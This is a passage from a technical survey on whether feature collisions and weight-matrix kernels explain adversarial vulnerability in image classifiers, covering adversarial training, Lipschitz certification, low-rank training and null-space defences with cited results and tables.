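| Claim | Example without harm | Evidence of harm to robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A layer loses directions | Averaging the identical pixels of "big MNIST" | Bhagoji and colleagues found a higher minimum loss under attack in small networks |
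| A decision rests on few directions | Classes that really differ in only one coordinate | Barsbey and colleagues measured lower robust accuracy in several architectures after concentrating the weights |
| Features share directions | Three classes 120 degrees apart | Stevinson and colleagues measured a large drop in toy networks, but almost none when they narrowed the last layer of an image classifier |

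The second claim is the best supported in realistic networks, because Barsbey and colleagues changed the concentration of the weights and then measured robust accuracy. Their result doesn't support the first claim, since sensitivity can rise without exact loss of information, as in the invertible network of Gao and colleagues. It also doesn't show that compression is the root cause of adversarial examples, because the less compressible networks were still vulnerable.

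## Do adversarially trained models escape?

Adversarially trained networks still have exact collisions, and their kernels are about as large as those of ordinary networks. Adversarial training mainly changes which differences between pictures a network ignores. These differences seem closer to the ones people ignore, although a large gap remains. Training with too large a perturbation budget also makes a network ignore differences that matter.

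### The kernels of robust networks

In the supplement to *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks*, Ozbulak and colleagues ran the same survey on adversarially trained networks that Salman, Ilyas and colleagues released with *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020). The table adds the clean ImageNet accuracy that Salman and colleagues measured for each kind of training. The last column gives the part of the total nullity that doesn't follow from the layers' shapes.

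| Network | Training budget | Clean accuracy | First-layer nullity | Total nullity | Total minus forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | none | 69.79% | 90 | 26,778 | 7 |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 0.01 | 69.90% | 84 | 26,772 | 1 |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 67.43% | 83 | 26,771 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | ℓ2, 5 | 45.59% | 83 | 26,771 | 0 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 75.80% | 84 | 40,701 | 18 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 0.01 | 75.68% | 83 | 40,684 | 1 |
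| ResNet-50 | ℓ2, 0.25 | 74.14% | 83 | 40,684 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | ℓ∞, 0.5/255 | 73.73% | 83 | 40,684 | 1 |
| VGG-16 | none | 73.66% | 0 | 53,357 | 21 |
| VGG-16 | ℓ2, 3 | 56.78% | 0 | 54,549 | 1,213 |

The supplement gives the ℓ∞ budget as 0.5, which can't be on the usual scale from 0 to 1, because an attacker with that budget could turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Salman and colleagues trained their ℓ∞ networks with budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The file names in Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) leave out the 255, as in one ending in "linf_eps4.0", and the supplement's 0.5 probably comes from such a label. Salman and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the norm could be the mistake instead, but the nullity would hardly depend on which explanation is right.

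The shape of a ResNet's first layer forces a nullity of at least 83, so adversarial training could remove only the few dimensions above that minimum. The ordinary ResNet-18 has seven of these, all in the first layer, so its 64 filters produce only 57 independent outputs. In the networks adversarially trained with budgets of 0.25 and 5, all 64 filters are independent.

Even this small change may have little to do with robustness. Most of it already appears in networks trained with an ℓ2 budget of 0.01, which, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 picture, shifts each colour value by less than a hundredth of a step on the 0–255 scale. The two ResNets also have nearly the same clean accuracy as the ordinary versions. Each row describes a single trained network, so a different random start or a slightly different training recipe could account for a difference of six or seven dimensions.

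The robust ResNet-50s all have exactly one more null dimension than their layer shapes require, and it isn't in the first layer. It probably comes from the final layer, which turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the loss. The gradient of the loss therefore never changes the sum of the 1,000 rows of weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking that sum towards zero. Once the sum is practically zero, each row equals minus the sum of the others, so the rank is 999 and the nullity is 1,049 instead of 1,048. In ResNet-18 the final layer has only 512 inputs, so its rank is at most 512 and losing one of the 1,000 rows doesn't reduce it. That fits the totals for the robust ResNet-18s, two of which have no extra dimensions.

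The adversarially trained VGG-16, by contrast, has a total nullity 1,192 higher than the ordinary one, so the robust network would be the riskier of the two if total nullity measured adversarial risk. But the networks may differ in more than adversarial training. Salman and colleagues trained a variant with batch normalization, which rescales each channel during training, and the ordinary network in the supplement may lack it. Ozbulak and colleagues don't say which layers account for the increase.

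These first-layer figures describe single windows for the ResNets, not whole images. But invariance of domain applies to every network in the table, so they all still have exact collisions, regardless of training method.

### The same shapes with very different robustness

Salman and colleagues report clean accuracy and performance on other tasks, but not robust accuracy under a standard attack. The most comparable network is a ResNet-101 in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026). It has the same first-layer shape, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack is 42.2% at the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255.

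CIFAR-10 allows a more direct comparison, because RobustBench, the leaderboard from which Bunzel took the defended models, lists many versions of one design, WideResNet-28-10. An ordinary version has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The best defended version has 92.16% and 67.73%. Another defended version, from 2020, has 91.03% and 0.00%, because its defence failed against AutoAttack. All these networks have essentially the same layer shapes, so they probably have almost the same nullity. Nullity therefore can't predict their robust accuracies, which range from 0% to 68%.

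Nullity might appear to track robustness better across different designs. Reznik and colleagues tested four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and the one with forced first-layer nullity was the least robust.

| Network | Parameters | Forced first-layer nullity | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 83 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 0 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
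| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 0 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 0 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

But ResNet-101 is also by far the smallest network, and it had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the others. The other three have the same forced nullity and still differ by more than 12 points. In the journal article, Ozbulak and colleagues plan a study of nullity and robustness. It would need to compare networks of the same size that were trained the same way, or it would mostly measure the effects of size and training.

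The conflict graphs from 2023 had already shown that adversarial training can make a small network's first layer less harmful without changing the layer's forced nullity.

The best robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, at a budget of 8/255, is 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) achieved it in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* with a very large network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic images. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%. The network that Mądry and colleagues published with their original method has a robust accuracy of 44.04% on the same leaderboard.

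Bunzel's highest figure, 75.28%, has since been lowered to 73.10% by a stronger attack. The figure came from MeanSparse, an operator that researchers added to the network by Bartoldson and colleagues after training. The operator sets a feature to its average value when the feature is already close to that average, so it deliberately creates collisions. Under AutoAttack, the operator seemed to add about 1.5 percentage points. The stronger attack, which approximates the operator's gradient, put the result slightly below that of the network without the operator. At least part of the apparent gain arose because the operator made it harder for AutoAttack to find adversarial examples.

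The best ImageNet entry in Bunzel's comparison is a Swin-L network with the same operator, at 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy. A stronger attack may lower the robust figure too. The plain Swin-L in the table above reaches a similar 62.3%, but it was tested on only 1,000 pictures, so the margin of error is about three points. The leaderboard's best networks therefore classify roughly 60% of ImageNet pictures correctly under attack.

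### What the features of robust networks preserve

Since the number of ignored directions hardly changes, any benefit must come from which directions the model ignores. One way to find out is to try to rebuild a target picture from its features. The method starts from a different picture and changes it step by step until its features are as close as possible to the target's. This searches for an approximate feature collision, which is harmless if the result looks like the target.

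Salman and colleagues summarize experiments of this kind by Engstrom and colleagues from 2019. The rebuilt picture resembled the target with an adversarially trained network but not with an ordinary one, even though the search used the same objective for both. Engstrom and colleagues suggested that adversarial training makes a network insensitive to changes that people ignore, which makes its features more like the ones people use.

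The rebuilt picture generally can't be an exact copy. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features just before the logits, so even a perfect match leaves at least 148,480 of the picture's 150,528 dimensions undetermined. A good reconstruction shows only that the search ended at a picture people can hardly tell from the target. Other pictures with the same features may look different. Li and colleagues had raised a similar worry about earlier reconstructions from ordinary networks. A stricter test would be to search for colliding pictures that look as different from the target as possible.

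Salman and colleagues froze each network, replaced its final layer with a new linear classifier and trained that classifier on a different task. The classifiers did better on average on all 12 datasets when the network had been adversarially trained than when it had been trained normally, though the gains were very small on three. This suggests that adversarial training does not simply throw away information about objects.

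| Dataset | Features of ordinary networks | Features of robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% |
| Aircraft models | 38.52% | 44.24% |
| Food | 65.73% | 69.32% |
| Flowers | 91.83% | 92.05% |
| Textures | 70.32% | 70.38% |

Salman and colleagues picked the best architecture and training budget for each dataset, then measured accuracy again with new random seeds so that the selection wouldn't inflate it. The robust networks did better, although they were less accurate on ImageNet. But a linear classifier can use only information that is present in a simple form, so the higher accuracy may mean that robust features are easier to read, not that they retain more information. The experiment also didn't test the new classifiers against adversarial attacks. Still, the result rules out the simple idea that adversarial training protects a network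 by making its features uninformative.

### Do people ignore the same things?

People can also judge colliding pictures directly. A model metamer is a picture optimized to produce the same internal features in a network as a natural picture, whether or not the two look alike. This makes it an approximate feature collision. Researchers test whether people still recognize the object in it. If they don't, the network's features leave out something people need to recognize the object.

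Reznik and colleagues describe the main results of a 2023 study by Feather and colleagues that used this method. Pictures optimized to control the features of adversarially trained networks have effects that carry over to people, which suggests that robust networks and people share some invariances. But networks also have invariances of their own. How well people recognized one network's metamers correlated closely with how well other networks recognized them. Since metamers that confused people tended to confuse other networks too, much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

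Comparisons of labels support the same conclusion. In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Golan and colleagues made pictures that two networks labeled differently, then asked people to judge them. When a robust network disagreed with an ordinary one, people tended to agree with the robust one. When two robust networks disagreed, people often couldn't recognize anything in the picture, which made the result hard to interpret.

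Reznik and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on ImageNet with pictures that do show something. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of a chosen class from a list of random numbers. For each pair of their four robust networks, they picked two classes, say lion and race car, and searched for a generated picture that one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator and did not change individual pixels directly. Six pairs of networks, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three pictures per combination gave 1,008 pictures.

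Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each picture received ten answers, and a person's choice matched the majority of the other nine 85.0 to 86.8% of the time. The networks matched people's choices much less often.

| Comparison | Agreement with a person's choice |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures made to divide it from another network | 48.6 to 51.3% |
| The same four networks, on pictures made to divide two other networks | 64.6 to 72.0% |
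| 17 further robust networks, average | 67.3% |
| Another person, average | 81.3% |

The result in the first row looks worse than it is. On every one of these pictures, the two networks give opposite answers and the person has to choose one of them, so exactly one network agrees with the person. The average over both networks is therefore 50% however accurate either one is, and the four scores do average exactly 50%. The informative part is how the agreement divides among the networks, which the design doesn't fix. If one of them had matched people as well as people match one another, it would have scored about 86% and the others about 38% on average. Reznik and colleagues show this with a simulation in which people answer according to one network's predictions, and that network then scores between 85.5 and 87.9%. None of the four came close, even when all ten people agreed on the answer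 or said that they were certain.

The 17 further networks provide a fairer test, because nobody had used them to make or select the pictures. They agree with people clearly more often than chance, but 14 percentage points less often than people agree with one another. They agree with one another just as often as they agree with people, 67.2% of the time. Among these networks, robust accuracy had no detectable relation to agreement with people, so a higher leaderboard position doesn't seem to bring a network closer to human judgement.

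The experiment compares only labels, so these pictures aren't feature collisions. Reznik and colleagues didn't test ordinary networks, so they can't say how much adversarial training helped. The pictures lie far outside the budget around any natural picture, where the training objective doesn't directly constrain the network, so the experiment is no evidence against the networks' measured robustness. It does show that a robust network can give a confident answer that nearly everyone would call wrong. Because the network's output is equal across large regions, each such picture has many neighbours with the same problem.

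Adversarial training thus seems to make a network's invariances more like people's, but not identical to them. The reconstructed images and the earlier comparisons between robust and ordinary networks support the claim that the invariances become more similar, and the ImageNet experiment supports the claim that they still differ.

### Budgets that hide real differences

Adversarial training makes a network ignore small changes whether or not they matter to the task. Salman and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial dataset in which a single pixel is 0 for one class and δ for the other, and all other pixels are zero. An ordinary classifier can separate the classes perfectly however small δ is. A network that has learned to ignore changes of length ε will treat the two classes as the same if δ is smaller than ε. An attacker can make the two pictures identical by changing each by only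 δ/2, so no classifier for this task could be robust to larger changes.

Their results on real datasets fit this explanation. The best training budget was an ℓ2 length of 3 for transfer to CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about ten times smaller for the other ten datasets. CIFAR pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarging them to ImageNet's size turns each pixel into a block, which increases the ℓ2 length of the differences between classes. Many of the other datasets require finer distinctions, such as between bird species or types of aircraft.

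To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all 12 datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. Accuracy then depended on the training budget in much the same way across the datasets. This supports the idea that a large budget makes a network lose fine detail, which does harm only when the task needs that detail. The result resembles "big MNIST", where the same kernel can be harmless because the classes don't differ along it.

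ImageNet contains many fine distinctions, including more than a hundred breeds of dog. Accuracy on unaltered pictures falls as the perturbation budget used in training grows, though it falls less for wider networks.

| Network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, ℓ2 budget of 5 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 45.59% | 24.20 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 56.13% | 19.67 |
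| ResNet-50, twice as wide | 76.97% | 60.94% | 16.03 |
| ResNet-50, four times as wide | 77.91% | 65.20% | 12.71 |

Some of this loss has causes other than merged features. A network with too little capacity or too few training images may fail to learn a robust rule even if it keeps the necessary information. Wider networks lose less, which suggests that limited capacity is part of the problem. This result is also hard to reconcile with the claim that extra width worsens adversarial risk by adding collisions.

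Attacks within the usual budgets are less likely to change what an image shows than those in the MNIST experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, where attackers could turn one digit into another. But in a human evaluation accompanying their scaling study, Bartoldson and colleagues reported that some images altered within the CIFAR-10 budget mislead people as well as networks. On such images, as on MNIST, robust accuracy counts a network's answer as wrong even when people would give the same one.

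This is consistent with the large distances Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes, because an attacker can mislead a person without turning one picture in the dataset into another. A 32-by-32 picture of a cat may already look a little like a dog, and a small change can be enough to make a person mistake it for one.

Misleading pictures of this kind limit the robust accuracy of any network that agrees with people. If an attacker could make 5% of test pictures misleading, such a network could reach at most 95%. Attacks lower the accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 network from 93.68% to 73.71%, a drop of about 20 points. Changed classes could explain the whole drop only if people also misread about a fifth of the test pictures after the attack.

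The proportion may also grow as networks improve. An attack on an ordinary network can exploit patterns that people don't notice, so the altered picture still looks like its old class. If a network relies on the same features as people, a successful attack has to change those features and is more likely to change what people see. More of the remaining errors would then be disputes about the right label, and training the network to keep its old answer on those pictures would create the harmful invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST.

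## What follows for defences

If colliding features made networks fragile, the obvious defence would be to shrink the kernels. *Exact Feature Collisions in Neural Networks* ends by listing possible ways to do this: compact networks, knowledge distillation, careful initialisation, pruning, spectral normalisation and weight decay. Ozbulak and colleagues leave all of them to future work. Much of their effect on the first layer's kernel follows from linear algebra, and several of them tend to enlarge that kernel.

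### Remedies meant to lower the nullity

A compact network has narrower layers, so its first matrix has fewer outputs for the same number of inputs, which raises the forced nullity. DeiT-Tiny's first matrix has a quarter as many outputs as DeiT-Base's, and its nullity is 576, compared with 1 for DeiT-Base. The total over all layers is nevertheless lower for DeiT-Tiny, at 7,490 compared with 27,653, because all its matrices are smaller. A defender who relied on that total would therefore choose DeiT-Tiny, even though it discards three quarters of a picture's dimensions at the first step.

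Knowledge distillation trains a small network to reproduce the outputs of a larger one. It doesn't change the small network's shape, so it can't lower the forced nullity. If the small network reproduced the larger one's logits perfectly, it would also reproduce every collision at the logits. It could inherit robustness in the same way, but that robustness wouldn't depend on the size of its kernels.

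Structured pruning removes whole units. Removing one from the first layer deletes a row of that layer's weight matrix, which raises its nullity by 1 unless the row was redundant. The next layer loses an input, so its nullity may fall. Pruning can therefore improve the total nullity even though the first layer discards more of its input.

Careful initialisation cannot reduce the nullity of a weight matrix any further. A matrix of independent random numbers from a continuous distribution has full rank with probability one, so its nullity is already the minimum its dimensions allow when training starts.

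Weight decay multiplies every weight by a number slightly below 1 at each training step. The gradient of the loss restores the directions that help with the task, while the others keep shrinking. With a factor of 0.9999, a singular value that the gradient doesn't restore falls below 0.005% of its original size after 100,000 steps. Weight decay therefore tends to create kernel directions, as it probably did in the final layer of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s.

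Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by its largest singular value. Singular values of 5, 1 and 0, for example, become 1, 0.2 and 0. The zero stays zero, so the kernel is unchanged and the division doesn't prevent collisions. It does limit how much the layer can enlarge an attacker's change, which is a good reason to use it.

Even a first layer with a nullity of 0 offers little protection. VGG-16 has such a layer, but *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) reports that a single-step gradient attack, which is weaker than attacks that take many steps, reduced the accuracy of an ordinary VGG-16 to 54.96%.

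### Layers that preserve distances

A better-founded approach limits how much each layer can enlarge a change in its input. The Lipschitz constant L of a map is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that if we know L for a whole network, running the network once on a picture is enough to guarantee a distance within which no change to the picture can alter its classification. For the ℓ2 norm, the argument has three steps.

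1. An attacker changes the picture by δ. The list of logits then moves by at most L‖δ‖.
2. The lead of the largest logit over another one is a difference between two entries of that list. The lead shrinks fastest when one entry falls and the other rises by the same amount, so it shrinks by at most √2 times the distance the list has moved.
3. The label therefore stays the same as long as √2 L‖δ‖ is smaller than the lead over the second-largest logit.

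This gives the certified radius:

radius = (largest logit − second-largest logit) / (√2 L)

With logits of 3.0 and 2.2 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.8/1.41, or about 0.57. Without a known L, a large lead for the top logit doesn't show that a network is robust. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-56 has a lead of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 picture, but a change of length 0.07 eliminates it. A network with L = 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture.

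Multiplying the constants of a deep network's layers gives an upper bound on L. The constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, and that of ReLU is 1. This bound is often much too high. For example, if one layer turns (a, b) into (a, 0.1b) and the next multiplies the first number by 0.1 and keeps the second, each layer has a constant of 1, but together they shrink every change to a tenth of its length. The certified radius is then ten times smaller than the true constant would give. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because all their singular values are 1, so they preserve every distance, as does any product of them.

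The certificate needs only layers whose singular values are at most 1. Some of these values may be zero, so a layer can have a nontrivial kernel, unlike an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix that drops the third coordinate qualifies and has a nullity of 1. Its kernel matters only if it removes a difference between classes, because no classifier can certify the correct labels of two pictures beyond the perturbation budget at which they conflict.

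A layer can preserve all distances only if it has at least as many outputs as inputs. DeiT-Tiny's first layer maps 768 inputs to 192 outputs, so its kernel would have 576 dimensions even if all 192 singular values were 1.

Some of the strongest certified networks contain collisions by design. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with up to 2 billion parameters from blocks that use orthogonal matrices. The activation function replaces some features with their absolute values, so 2 and −2 collide. Near the end, a pooling step replaces each channel's grid of values with its ℓ2 length, so any two grids of equal length collide. Neither step can increase the distance between two inputs, so the certificate remains valid.

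Hu and colleagues also had to give up ordinary convolution. They prove that a filter much smaller than the picture, acting on a single channel with opposite edges of the picture joined, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the picture and perhaps reverse its sign. The filter (1, 3, 1) does not preserve distances, because it makes some waves five times as high and leaves others unchanged. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. To keep each matrix orthogonal during training, the optimiser rotates it slightly instead of adding the gradient to it.

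The table gives the accuracy of the largest LipNeXt model in each setting. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated ℓ2 length.

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
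| CIFAR-10, extra synthetic pictures | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100, extra synthetic pictures | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

A separate ImageNet model, trained for larger changes, has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.

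These figures aren't directly comparable with the best robust accuracy under attack, which is about 74% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The largest CIFAR-10 radius in the table is 0.42, slightly less than the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. A change of length 0.42 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values moves each value by about 2/255, so the certificate covers about a quarter of the usual ℓ∞ budget. On a 224-by-224 image, a radius of 36/255 covers ℓ∞ changes of less than 0.1/255.

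Standard attention, the operation that transformers use to combine patches, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, so this defence doesn't yet cover one of the most successful designs.

The proof also assumes exact arithmetic. A popular method for estimating the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. In one demonstration that Brau and colleagues describe, a published certifier marked an MNIST network as robust on 98.42% of the test pictures at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found false certificates even when the certifier computed exactly, because the network still rounded its numbers.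 An adversary who controls the weights can cause such errors on ordinary test pictures at standard budgets. Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding error over all the allowed changes and include that bound in the certificate.

Even a correct certificate guarantees only that the model's predicted label stays the same. Tramèr and colleagues exploited this on MNIST by changing the true class of digits within a certified budget.

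### Removing dimensions on purpose

Some defences deliberately enlarge the kernel by removing directions from the picture before classifying it. This helps if the attacker needs those directions and the classifier doesn't, as with averaging identical pixels in "big MNIST".

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, found that the directions attacks exploit in trained networks are largely the same ones the networks use to classify images. They collected attacks made with DeepFool, an algorithm that looks for the smallest change that alters a network's label, and calculated the directions these attacks shared. They then projected images onto some of these directions and measured how well the networks classified them. The directions the attacks used most were also the most useful for classification, and a relatively small number of them preserved most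 of the accuracy.

Jetley and colleagues then tested a simple defence on AlexNet. It shrinks each 227-by-227 picture and enlarges it again before classification. Shrinking to 100 by 100 leaves 30,000 of 154,587 pixel values, so the step discards at least 124,587 dimensions, about 81% of the total. The table shows how often attacks made for the undefended network changed the label, at their original length and at 3 and 10 times that length.

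| Reduced width | Clean accuracy | Labels changed, original length | Labels changed, 3 times the length | Labels changed, 10 times the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (no reduction) | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.80% | 32.75% | 88.95% | 97.65% |
| 150 | 53.50% | 35.55% | 77.90% | 95.65% |
| 100 | 48.10% | 41.65% | 59.95% | 88.30% |

The defence seems to block more than half of the attacks at their original length. But DeepFool stops almost as soon as the label changes, so weakening an attack even slightly can make it fail. Scaling the attacks to ten times their original length restores most of their effect, and they are still only about 1.5% as long as the image. The strongest reduction removes 81% of the dimensions, but the attacks keep 59% of their average length.

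Those attackers didn't know about the defence. When Jetley and colleagues adapted DeepFool to it by restricting the attack to the directions that survive the reduction, DeepFool was as effective as it had been against the original network. The defence therefore didn't protect against an informed attacker, and it reduced clean accuracy by almost ten percentage points.

Later experiments measured how many dimensions an attacker needs. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) restricted attacks to changes within a randomly chosen subspace. They tested a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. The attacks' success rate dropped markedly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the picture's dimensions.

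For a subspace with d of the n input dimensions, success depended almost entirely on one number:

ε × (d/n)^(1/q), where q = 2 for the ℓ2 norm and q = 1 for the ℓ∞ norm

A two-class linear classifier shows where the rule comes from. Let its score be w · x + b, with a positive score for one class and a negative score for the other. The smallest ℓ2 change that brings the score to zero is along w and has length |w · x + b|/‖w‖. If the attacker must stay in a subspace, only the part of w inside it counts. A random d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space contains on average d/n of the squared length of w, so this part is about √(d/n) times as long as w. The attacker therefore needs a change about √(n/d) times as large.

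| Share of dimensions open to the attacker | ℓ2 budget for the same success | ℓ∞ budget for the same success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 25% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 10 times | 100 times |

The rule doesn't work as well for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. It also describes random subspaces, and an attacker who can choose the subspace will do better.

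Projecting every picture onto a random quarter of its dimensions would make attacks easier in the ℓ2 norm. Such a projection typically halves the distance between two pictures, so it also halves the budget at which they conflict. The work of Godfrey and colleagues might suggest that attacks would become twice as hard, but they restricted the attacker and left the picture and the network alone, while a projection also removes part of the difference between the classes. Shrinking a photograph is probably less harmful than a random projection, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and the smaller picture keeps most of that difference.

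### Robust low-rank training

Engineers also remove dimensions to save memory. They write an n-by-n weight matrix as W = USVᵀ, where S is an r-by-r matrix and U and V each have r perpendicular columns of length 1. If r is much smaller than n, the three factors contain far fewer numbers than W, but W has a nullity of at least n − r.

Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023), in *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, observed that low-rank networks can match the clean accuracy of full-rank ones and still be easier to attack. They attribute this to the condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one, rather than to the kernel. In a small network trained on MNIST, the condition numbers grew moderately with full matrices but rose drastically under three methods of low-rank training that removed 80% of the parameters. Their remedy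 keeps the rank low and all the nonzero singular values within a narrow band.

Schotthöfer and colleagues report figures for VGG-16. The singular values in the table come from one layer, while the accuracy is for the whole network under a one-step attack with an ℓ2 norm of 0.3.

| Training | Largest singular value | Smallest nonzero singular value | Condition number | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
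| Full rank | 1.86 | 0.94 | 1.97 | 54.96% |
| Low rank (64 in this layer) | 2.78 | 0.82 | 3.38 | 43.39% |

To make the singular values more equal, they add a penalty to the training loss:

R(S) = ‖SᵀS − α²I‖, where α² is the average of the squared singular values

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, and I is the identity matrix. If S has singular values 3 and 1, their squares average 5, and the penalty is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. If both values equal √5, the penalty is zero. W has rank 2 and the same nullity in both cases, so the penalty can improve the layer without recovering any lost dimensions.

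On UCM, a collection of aerial photographs, the penalty raised VGG-16's accuracy under a smaller attack, of length 0.1, from 72.41% to 78.68%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 93.92% to 94.61%. With and without the penalty, the network had about 95% fewer parameters than the full one. The penalty worked less well with LoRA, which doesn't keep the columns of U and V perpendicular, so the singular values of S aren't those of W. With LoRA, accuracy was 88.57% on clean pictures and 73.81% under attack.

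These results suggest that the sizes of the nonzero singular values matter more for robustness than how many are zero. They also fit the finding by Barsbey and colleagues that networks become more fragile when a few directions dominate the weights. But a condition number of 1 isn't enough for robustness, because the largest singular value must also be small. The figures come from one-step attacks, so robust accuracy under a strong attack may be considerably lower.

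The theory behind both methods has a gap for inputs that lie mostly in the kernel. Both groups argue that the product of the condition numbers limits the network's relative sensitivity, which is the relative change in the output divided by the relative change in the input. The matrix with the single row (1, 0) has condition number 1 and maps the input (0.01, 1) to 0.01. Raising the first coordinate by 0.01 changes the input by only about 1% but doubles the output, so the relative sensitivity is about 100 rather than at most 1. The limit holds for a linear layer only if the input has no kernel component.

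### Defences aimed at the collisions themselves

A defender can train the network to respond to differences it wrongly ignores, instead of changing the size of the kernel. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* does this by adding invariance-based examples, with their new labels, to adversarial training.

Invariance-based examples can conflict with ordinary adversarial examples if the budget is too large. In the one-dimensional task where the true class changes from A to B at 3, ordinary adversarial training on the class-A example at 1 with a budget of 3.5 penalises any label other than A for inputs up to 4.5. An invariance-based example at 4 has the label B, so no classifier can satisfy both requirements. The defender has to reduce the budget or exclude such inputs from the ordinary attacks. People also have to label the altered pictures, which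 is feasible for handwritten digits but expensive for ImageNet's thousand classes.

Null-space augmentation, by contrast, teaches the network to ignore more. Liu, Singh and colleagues measured the first-layer nullities of eight vision transformers in 2024. These models already ignore changes in the kernel of the patch layer, so the researchers looked for noise that the later, nonlinear layers almost ignore too, adjusting it until adding it to pictures hardly changed the output. They then trained the models further on pictures with this noise and the original labels. They report better robustness to both adversarial and natural changes. The method therefore improved robustness by encouraging approximate collisions between pictures of the same class.

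A defender could also inspect the part of the input that the first layer discards. For example, if the layer's matrix has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), its kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 0), and the kernel component of an input (a, b, c) has length |a − b|/√2.

| Input | Features | Length of kernel component |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (5, 4, 2) | (9, 2) | 0.71 |
| Null-space search, (8, 1, 2) | (9, 2) | 4.95 |
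| Ordinary attack, (6, 5, 2) | (11, 2) | 0.71 |

If ordinary pictures rarely have a kernel component longer than 2, a threshold at 2 detects the picture from the null-space search, even though the network can't distinguish it from the original. The threshold misses the ordinary attack, which changes the features and leaves the kernel component unchanged. This limitation is general, because the shortest successful ℓ2 attack has no kernel component. An attacker who does use the kernel can keep the picture's kernel component below the threshold.

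Deleting the kernel component instead of checking it would achieve nothing, since the first layer already ignores it. The check would be more useful for similarity scores and saliency maps, which a null-space search can make misleading. It works best where the kernel is large, as in DeiT-Tiny, and can't be used on ViT-Large, whose first matrix has no kernel.

### Could collisions be made hard to find?

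A hash function turns a long message into a short code, so some messages must share a code. Cryptographers accept that these collisions exist and design hash functions so that finding one is practically impossible. Two studies consider whether a neural network layer could have the same property.

In *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, Benedetti and colleagues swap the usual roles of weights and data. The data form a fixed random matrix, and the input is a list of weights, each +1 or −1. A collision is two different lists of weights that produce the same labels for all the data points. The calculation is the same for a layer with fixed random weights and inputs of +1 and −1.

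The evidence that collisions are hard to find comes from an overlap gap. For one choice of the square-wave activation, once the number of outputs exceeds about 0.7 times the number of inputs, no five collisions of a certain type can all be moderately similar to one another. This gap prevents algorithms whose answer changes only gradually with the matrix from finding such collisions. Pairs of nearly identical inputs remain a problem, so the proposal first encodes the input to keep any two valid inputs far apart.

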